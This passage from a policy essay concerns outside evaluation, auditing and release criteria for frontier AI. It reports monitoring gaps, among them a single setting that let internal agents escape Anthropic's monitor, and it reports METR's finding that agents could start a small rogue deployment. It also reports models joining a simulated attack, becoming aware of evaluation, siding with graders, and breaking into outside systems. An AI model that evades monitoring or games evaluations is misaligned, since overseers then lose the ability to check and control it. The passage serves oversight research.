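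Tiers are a sensible answer to both problems, but the industry group's version lets the tier for some information, including the main findings, depend on the results. A developer could then publish a reassuring result but share an alarming one with only a small group, so readers would get a safer picture than the developer has. A standard should require developers to assign each field to a tier before testing begins. If a result were too dangerous to publish, the developer would still have to announce that it had withheld one and name the body that has seen it.

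## Who checks the evidence and with what access

A careful reader can find weak arguments in an evidence file, but can't tell from the file alone whether the developer left out a bad result or tested a different model from the one it sells. Developers lose money when a release is delayed, so they have a reason to read doubtful results in their own favour. They also miss problems by accident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not flag as severely misaligned, although it had a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

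Outsiders can check a developer's evidence by repeating its tests, running new ones, or auditing the process behind them. "Independently evaluated" could mean any of these, although each requires different access and supports different conclusions.

### Repeating, testing and auditing

Evaluators who repeat a test to check a reported score need the exact model version, test items, code and settings. Logs of the original run can also help them find out why two scores differ. An evaluator who has only the public product can rerun a public benchmark on it, but a different score wouldn't prove that the developer made a mistake, because the developer may have changed the model or its safeguards since the original test.

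Repeating every test is expensive, and repeating a few picked at random can miss the faulty ones, just as the EU Code's five random samples can miss cheating. It makes more sense to start with the few evaluations on which the release decision depends.

Evaluators run new tests to look for problems the developer's tests missed. They need an interface that accepts thousands of automated requests, and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because a refusal can look like a lack of ability. The model's written reasoning helps evaluators tell the two apart. An evaluator with access to only the public product can prove that it gives dangerous help by finding an example, but if they find none, they can't say whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards hid it. For claims about the safeguards themselves, the public product is the right version to test.

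Auditors check whether the developer did what it says it did, such as running every test on its list and following its own release rule. They need internal documents, records of decisions, computing logs and interviews with staff. Access to the model is not a substitute, because querying it won't reveal whether a manager overruled the safety team. Without this evidence, an auditor can judge whether the written policies make sense but has to trust the developer's claim that staff follow them.

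### Missed dangers and false alarms

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides external access into model access, information about the model, and time to evaluate it. Outside evaluators are often short of all three. They can usually send the model questions but not examine its internals, and they tend to get days rather than weeks. For example, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

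Poor access leads to false negatives, where a dangerous ability exists but the evaluator misses it. It also leads to false positives, where the evaluator overestimates the danger, perhaps because there was no time to rerun a test or find out how the developer had set up the model. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability. A short test through an interface detects the ability half the time when it exists, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is:

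(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 19%

If deeper access raised the detection rate to 90% and cut false alarms to 2%, the chance that a model is harmful despite a clean result would be about 4%. Alarms would be right about 95% of the time, compared with about 68% after the short test. Developers can therefore benefit from giving more access, because a hurried evaluator may raise an alarm about a harmless model.

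The paper proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. At AL1, evaluators can query the model and read its output, but they get minimal information about the model. At AL2, they get substantial information and can also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At AL3, they have full access to the model and can train it further. AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while AL3 might suit a model far more capable than its predecessors, or a release that depends on the evaluation.

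Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues believe that these levels match the three standards in the EU Code of Practice's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. The Code doesn't say which kind of access each standard involves, so a developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about it. The levels would still be useful as labels, because a standard could require every external report to state which level of access the evaluator had, for how long, and which requests the developer refused.

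### The EU Code's rule and its exemptions

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to testing them internally. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate information, time and access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's internals and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without permission. Otherwise a developer could collect an evaluator's private questions and train the next model on them.

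Under one of the two exemptions, a developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that already counts as a safe reference. To qualify, the model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on simple benchmarks (apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk), and have no other known difference that would materially raise the risk. Regulators should look at these comparisons first, because the developer makes them itself and they determine whether anyone else checks its evidence.

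The other exemption applies when a developer searches early but finds nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The *Position Statement* from interface argued that a failed four-week search should be the only exemption, which would have closed the gap in the rule on similar models.

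To count as independent, an evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory and must reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies are supposed to ensure this. The definition leaves open how much money creates dependence. Losing a $1 million contract would hardly affect a large accounting firm, but an evaluator with $3 million in yearly income might have to lay off staff. The definition also doesn't give the evaluator a right to publish.

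### Four levels of assurance

A thorough test of one model doesn't establish whether its developer is careful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for a correct finding about one part of a company that misleads people about the whole. For example, an auditor may approve the flagship chatbot while staff use a riskier model internally. The developer may relax a filter after the audit, or combine parts that are safe separately into an unsafe product. It may also protect the public product well but store the model's weights (its trained parameters) insecurely, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

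Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; an interface to several versions, reasoning traces, filters on or off, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in the documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
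| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, safety cases, decision records, staff interviews | Careless practice, cherry-picked results, policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; every model, process and relevant employee | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
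| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still required research, and they guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

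The best part of the proposal is its list, for each level, of what auditors can't detect. An AAL-1 auditor could report that three weeks of testing through an interface produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the developer's internal tests gave the same results when repeated, and that the company followed its release rule. Neither auditor could rule out that the company has a secret model that can give such help. A standard should require auditors to print these limits beside their conclusion.

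The names of the assurance levels could mislead buyers, though. A level measures confidence in the finding, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. If the company then advertised "an AAL-3 audit", it would probably sound safe. The assurance levels are also easy to confuse with the access levels AL1 to AL3. An evaluator with complete access to one model for three weeks has AL3 access but may know almost nothing about the rest of the company.

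Auditors also need a rule for when a developer withholds information. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors assume the worst if the developer has no good reason, much as financial auditors qualify their opinion when a client won't show them the records. Without such a rule, a developer with damaging information would do better by withholding it than by cooperating.

### Evaluators inside the company

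Evaluators can find some faults only if they have inside access. In March 2026 one employee of the evaluator METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's. METR found that changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitor no longer covered it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. It also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

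METR and Redwood Research did similar work at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six. They still could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and an evaluator have to settle before such an assessment. Their recommendations focus on the risks of AI that developers use internally.

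| Question | Recommendation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on them, and model alignment | Nobody has yet tried out a review of the restrictions |
| How do they gather information? | The same access to systems, people and documents as staff who do similar work | Staff may censor themselves or move sensitive talk elsewhere |
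| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Evaluators may grow too close to the company |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with targeted inquiries after serious incidents or major changes | If the assessment isn't continuous, they rely on the developer to report such events |
| What are the terms? | Agreement beforehand on access, security, independence and legal protection | Nobody can foresee every request |
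| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with the evaluator in control of the text | Details can expose weaknesses or trade secrets |
| Who has to act? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body | The employee may play down bad news |

The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would say whether any removal affected the conclusions. In a later stage, evaluators could take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

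Continuous access would help testers find problems that they can't see in a finished model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a training run of OpenAI's o3 in which the model went from writing about being evaluated in 2% of cases to over 20%. A tester who saw only the last version wouldn't know about the rise. If the model had later learned to leave such thoughts out of what it wrote, the tester might not see any sign of them.

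Developers take a legal risk when they let evaluators in. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. An AI developer might fear a similar order, and while embedded assessments remain voluntary, it can avoid the risk by not hosting one. The companies that most need inspection could then be the least likely to allow it. This is a good argument for making assessments compulsory once the methods work. Illinois's SB 315 goes part of the way by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules.

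For now, embedded assessments depend on promises from chief executives. Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators on an ongoing basis, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman has promised that evaluators at OpenAI will have access similar to an employee's.

### METR's risk report

The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and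 opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

This arrangement improved on earlier ones because the companies had no right to approve the public report. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had the final say over what its system cards included about external tests.

METR was open about the weaknesses of its own process. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without METR telling the public. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not central to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies. A reader commented below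 the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Companies' right to withdraw without public disclosure does the most harm to the evidence. If companies stay when the findings are mild and withdraw when they are serious, the published results will look too good, and readers won't know that any company withdrew. METR's conclusion was unflattering, so this may not have happened here. A standard should still require evaluators to announce each assessment when it begins and to report any withdrawal.

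### Payment, qualifications and security

In most industries the company under audit pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm. People moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait for a set period. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. For example, developers could pay into a common fund and a regulator could choose the auditors.

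An evaluator that takes no fees from developers can still depend on them. METR says AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer could hurt such an evaluator by withdrawing that access. Standards on independence should therefore cover access as well as money, for instance by forbidding developers to cut off an evaluator because of its findings.

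It is also unclear who is qualified. Under the Code, evaluators can show expertise through a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, the design of a recognised evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. These criteria help assess a person's skill but give little indication of whether their employer would stand up to a client. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialties, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation. Their model is the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. interface wants the EU's AI Office to run an accreditation scheme.

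Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave too few auditors. Many of the people who know how to examine an advanced model have worked for a company that builds one, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues think that excluding all of them would be impractical. They prefer disclosing and managing conflicts, and rotating evaluators where there are enough of them. That is reasonable for now, but disclosing a conflict helps little if readers have no other auditor to turn to.

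Developers' security worries are partly justified. An evaluator with access to a model version that never refuses could misuse it, and so could someone who steals the evaluator's password. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help an outsider work out its size and design. Outside testers can also contribute to accidents, such as the break-ins Anthropic reported in July, which began in Irregular's test environment.

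Embedded evaluators can see more than remote ones partly because working on site with company laptops reduces the risk of theft. Anthropic and UK AISI have also tried software that lets an evaluator and a developer work together without revealing their secrets to each other, though only on small models that were not in commercial use. But developers can take security too far. If a company escorts an evaluator to every interview and controls their notes, staff may be afraid to speak and readers may doubt the report.

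### Audits before agreed criteria

The largest American developers have promised to hire auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the accord's launch.

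The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the companies. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. There is no penalty for missing the date, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

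International promises are vaguer. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, commits its signatories to outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Under this wording, a signatory could decide that outside testing is never appropriate for its models and still claim to comply.

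Under the Accord, companies must choose their auditors a month before the control standards are due. The auditors may not know what they will have to check, and the companies can't judge who is competent to check it. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules.

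Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company didn't write. AI auditors who lack such rules could check a developer against its own policy, but a vague policy is easy to satisfy. For example, if the policy allows a release whenever managers consider the risk acceptable, almost any release would comply, and a clean audit would mean almost nothing.

Early audits can still be useful. Brundage and colleagues distinguish between verifying a company's claims and judging its practices against a standard, and verification can start now. Even before control standards are settled, an auditor can check whether a developer ran 400 hours of red teaming on the version it released. Some faults are also obvious without a standard, such as an agent being able to escape monitoring through a change to one setting. Until agreed criteria exist, auditors should report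 which claims they verified and which faults they found, name the author of any policy they judged the developer against, and avoid the word "compliant".

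## How much evidence is enough, and for how long

Even after an auditor confirms that a developer ran the tests it reported, someone has to decide whether the results justify releasing the model. An acceptance criterion makes that decision predictable because the developer sets it before seeing the results. Ziosi and colleagues place the setting of criteria in risk planning, the first stage of risk management, before anyone has measured a risk. A usable criterion specifies the measure, the limit, how to treat uncertainty and what happens if the model fails.

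### Why the rule should use the pessimistic end

Suppose a developer may release an agent with ordinary safeguards only if it can solve no more than 15% of a certain kind of hacking task. The agent solves 30 of 250 tasks, or 12%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 16%. It passes if the limit applies to the score alone, but fails if the limit applies to the upper end of the interval, because its true rate could plausibly be 16%.

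Judging an agent by its score alone is unreliable near the 15% limit. An agent with a true rate of 16% should fail, but it would score 15% or less on about a third of such tests. Under the upper-end rule, it would pass less than 2% of the time.

The upper-end rule also gives the developer a reason to run bigger tests. If the agent solved 12% of 1,000 tasks, the interval would shrink to 10–14% and the agent would pass. Under a rule based on the score alone, the developer has no reason to run more than a handful of tasks, because three successes in 25 also make 12%, even though the true rate could be as high as 30%.

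The drawback is that acceptable models fail more often. An agent with a true rate of 12% would pass the upper-end rule only about 31% of the time with 250 tasks, and 82% of the time with 1,000. A developer should calculate the chance of passing before testing, or it may have to delay a model that meets the limit. For measures where a high score is good, such as the share of attacks that a filter blocks, the lower end is the pessimistic one.

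### Safety margins

The interval covers only the luck of which tasks the tester used. The testers may also have missed some of the agent's ability, or users may find better tools for it next month. A safety margin allows for errors like these:

upper end of the interval + margin ≤ limit

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. Its examples of this uncertainty are abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that don't bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

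One way to set the margin is to use another of the Code's examples, the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Suppose the scores of a developer's last six models rose by up to five points in the months after release, as users found better prompts and tools. A margin of five points would then be easy to defend. With that margin, the agent that solved 12% of 1,000 tasks would fail, since 14 + 5 = 19. A developer that chose its margin after seeing this result would be tempted to choose one point. A margin also can't correct a test that measures the wrong construct, because nobody knows how far off the test is.

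### Who has to prove what

The first result's interval of 8–16% includes the 15% limit, so neither a regulator trying to prove that the agent exceeds the limit nor a developer trying to prove that it stays within the limit would succeed. Whenever the interval includes the limit, the party with the burden of proof loses.

There are good reasons to put that burden on the developer, which controls the model and the records and profits from the release. The Code largely does this, since signatories may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, and they must justify that conclusion to the AI Office. Its recitals also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully. In May 2025, Anthropic applied similar reasoning when it adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it couldn't rule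 that out.

The argument against requiring proof of safety is that it can be very expensive. The trial of novice hackers could need 980 people per group even for a chatbot that met its criterion. If every writing assistant had to undergo such a trial, people would lose useful products and gain little protection.

The strength of the evidence should therefore depend on what a wrong decision would cost. If wrongly releasing a model does s times as much damage as wrongly holding it back, release makes sense only when the chance that the model is unacceptable is below:

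1 / (1 + s)

A 10% chance is tolerable when s = 9, but the chance has to be below 0.1% when s = 999. Nobody can estimate s precisely for a catastrophe, and a 95% interval doesn't translate directly into a 5% chance of being wrong. But the formula shows why the usual 95% is too lenient for the worst harms.

Irreversibility raises s. Suppose a fault in a model does $1 million of damage a week. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after four weeks, the total is $4 million. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model, and three years of the same damage would come to about $156 million. A standard could set out a scale like this one:

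| Worst plausible outcome | Minimum evidence | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to undo, such as clumsy writing advice | The developer's own tests | Score within the limit |
| Serious but recoverable, such as thousands of wrong refunds | Trials on sampled real requests, with checked graders | Upper end of the 95% interval within the limit |
| Deaths or a major attack, with a model the developer can withdraw | Several kinds of test, an elicitation record and an outside evaluator | Upper end of the 99% interval, plus a margin, within the limit |
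| The same harm, with downloadable weights | The same evidence, with safeguards removed and extra training | The same rule with a larger margin, and no credit for later repairs |

### Risk tiers in the EU Code and in company frameworks

A signatory of the Code must define measurable tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, including at least one tier its model hasn't reached. It must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached. This makes it harder to invent a new tier only after a model has crossed the old one.

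The signatory then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If any of these is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the signatory must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code sets no numerical thresholds for the tiers, so two companies could define the same tier at very different levels of model ability.

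Companies' own frameworks had a similar structure in their 2025 versions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two thresholds. A model that reached "High" needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined "critical capability levels" and used early-warning tests to flag a model before it reached such a level, which is a form of safety margin.

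OpenAI's version also let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Code's acceptance rules have no such exception. Companies revise these frameworks often, so an auditor needs to know which version applied to a particular release. The Code requires a version number, a date and an explanation of each change.

### Which measure should trigger stricter demands

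A developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will cross the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 operations. But the threshold measures training computation, not ability, and better algorithms get more ability from the same computation. Capability scores are more closely related to potential harm, but they depend on how well testers draw out a model's abilities, and they lose their value once models score near the maximum.

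Signatories of the Code also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define themselves. The trigger points can depend on time, training computation, stage of development, user access, the computing power available when the model runs, or the model's tools and permissions. The tests don't have to meet the Code's full standard of rigour, so developers can run them often.

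In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another trigger. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. Perplexity is usually expressed as its logarithm, which researchers also call pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

N is the number of pieces of text, called tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a 37% chance would score 0.99, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would score 0.69.

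Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's models went from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68–0.70, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning. Pachocki did not say where that limit should be.

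There may not be much time to decide. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's figure had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At the new rate, a model would go from 0.8 to 0.70 in about eight months, rather than the four and a half years it would have taken at the old rate.

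Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up.

### Anthropic's reply and the problem of gaming

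Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

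Kaplan's second objection, 凤凰网科技 reported, was that developers could make the loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. The third was that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. The experiment on o3, in which versions from later in training sided more strongly with the grader, gives that worry some support.

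Some gaming could be easy to spot and some very hard. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, gave the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, although it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to tell whether a new training objective or an unusual way of dividing text into tokens was gaming or ordinary research.

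Even honest developers can get misleading comparisons. Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, giving each a total loss of 130. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.65. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts.

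Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate model won't always have the lower perplexity. For example, suppose one model gets 60% of two-way choices right and always reports 60% confidence, while another gets 70% right but always reports 99%. The first has a log-perplexity of 0.67 and the second 1.39, because perplexity penalises confident mistakes heavily. The more accurate model would therefore be further from the limit.

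Larsen and colleagues still supported a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worried more that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the pause and save them up. If the limit then ended, or if someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. They preferred a rule that also restricted this unused progress.

Kaplan proposed tracking three things alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A standard could apply stricter demands as soon as a model passed the limit on any of these measures. A rule with a loss limit just above GPT-4.5's figure and a capability limit of 140 would have caught GPT-4.5, o1 (which scored 142.5) and o3. Developers would then gain little by gaming one measure. Perplexity is more useful as one of these triggers than as an acceptance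 criterion, because a low value indicates that a model needs more testing but not what harm it could do.

### Why evidence expires

A test result describes a particular version of a model, with particular tools, tested by people who knew certain techniques. If the agent that solved 12% of hacking tasks gets a better code debugger, it might solve 22% without any further training, and a newly published prompt might have the same effect. Wider use matters too, because a fault that occurs once in a million conversations will rarely appear in a pilot but can occur every day in a popular product.

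Under the Code, signatories must update their Model Report, the file they send to the AI Office, whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for acceptable risk no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds are:

- a condition that the developer itself said would undermine the case
- a material change in the model's abilities, tendencies or tools, including more computing power when it runs
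- a material change in how people use it or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new evidence that the original tests were inaccurate, or much better test methods

If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change. If the update is needed for another reason, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time". Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk.

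The exemption for unchanged models is reasonable as long as developers take the last item on the list seriously. Outsiders can learn to get more out of an unchanged model, which makes its old score too low. A standard could address this by requiring a short repeat of the decisive tests every six months, using the best elicitation methods then available.

Signatories must also review their whole framework at least once a year and consider how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months. At the pace Cotra and colleagues measured, OpenAI's loss would fall as much in that time as in seven years at the earlier rate. A yearly review is therefore a weak safeguard unless events can trigger an earlier one. The Code requires an earlier review when, for instance, an incident suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable.

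### "Similarly safe" models

Testing every minor variant from scratch would waste effort, so the Code lets developers compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, with its report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model in detail and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

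A model from before July 2025 can therefore serve as the reference without having gone through the full process. Its record in use is some evidence of safety, but perhaps nobody has looked for the danger in question.

The developer of a similarly safe model can skip the outside evaluator, the six-monthly updates and the published summary of its report, so the comparison with the reference model has to be sound. The Code lets the new model's benchmark scores exceed the reference model's by a "negligible margin of error", but doesn't say how large that may be. Suppose both models take the same 200 tasks, and the new model solves 14 that the reference model fails, while the reference model solves 12 that the new one fails. The new model leads by one percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to 6 points. A developer could call the one-point lead negligible,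 although a six-point rise, which the interval doesn't rule out, might matter. The Code does require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, so the AI Office could insist that the upper end of the interval stay within a stated limit.

Small increases can also add up when each new model is compared only with the previous release, as can happen in uplift trials. A standard should require comparisons with both the previous release and the last model that had a full outside evaluation.

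### Monitoring and incident reports

Users try things that testers didn't think of. The Code requires monitoring after release and suggests user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and searches of public forums and known malware. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

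Serious incidents have separate deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of fundamental rights

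The developer must add an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report includes an analysis of the cause, the part that can improve future tests. But short deadlines achieve little if the developer isn't looking for incidents. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems from April 2026, and the company didn't find out until late July.

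Field results should be able to overturn a claim made before release. Suppose a developer claims that its refund agent fails in fewer than one in 10,000 jobs, based on 30,000 trials without a failure. In its first month the agent handles 200,000 jobs, and customers report 40 confirmed failures. That is one in 5,000, and even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, about one in 7,000, is above the claimed rate. The true rate is probably higher than one in 5,000, since some customers won't have noticed a failure or reported it.

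The developer should withdraw the claim, restrict the agent, find out what the 30,000 clean trials missed, and recheck any other claim that relied on those trials. It shouldn't add them to the total to lower the failure rate, because they evidently left out something that happens in real use.

An absence of failure reports is weaker evidence than an absence of failures. If the agent failed at a rate of one job in 10,000, it would fail about 20 times in 200,000 jobs. If customers reported one failure in ten, the developer would expect two reports but would receive none about 14% of the time. Checking a random sample of completed jobs would show how many failures customers miss.

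### Fixed thresholds or expert judgement

With a fixed threshold, everyone knows in advance what will happen if it is crossed. A developer can plan for it, an outsider can check it, and a manager can't easily dismiss it just before a launch. Larsen and colleagues consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a definite number. But developers can train towards a number, and a threshold can stay in force after its test has stopped being useful. For example, a limit of 15% on a set of hacking tasks means little once the answers are online.

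Experts can notice that test answers have leaked, or that an agent just below the limit gets most of the way through every attack. They can also be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The three psychiatrists who rated the same chatbot responses barely agreed, and the Nimrod's safety case started from the assumption that the aircraft was safe. Experts who work for the developer have a further reason to accept a borderline result.

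Thresholds and expert judgment work best together when experts can add to a threshold's requirements more easily than they can relax them. Crossing a threshold should automatically bring stricter safeguards and an outside evaluation. Experts should be free to demand more than that. To demand less, they should need written reasons and the agreement of someone the developer doesn't employ, because otherwise every threshold becomes negotiable.

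Regulators can also make expert judgement easier to check by asking for probabilities. Before a release, each reviewer could record an estimate of the chance that the model will exceed its limit within six months. If outcomes that a panel rates at 5% happen 25% of the time, the regulator has good reason to widen the safety margin or replace the panel.
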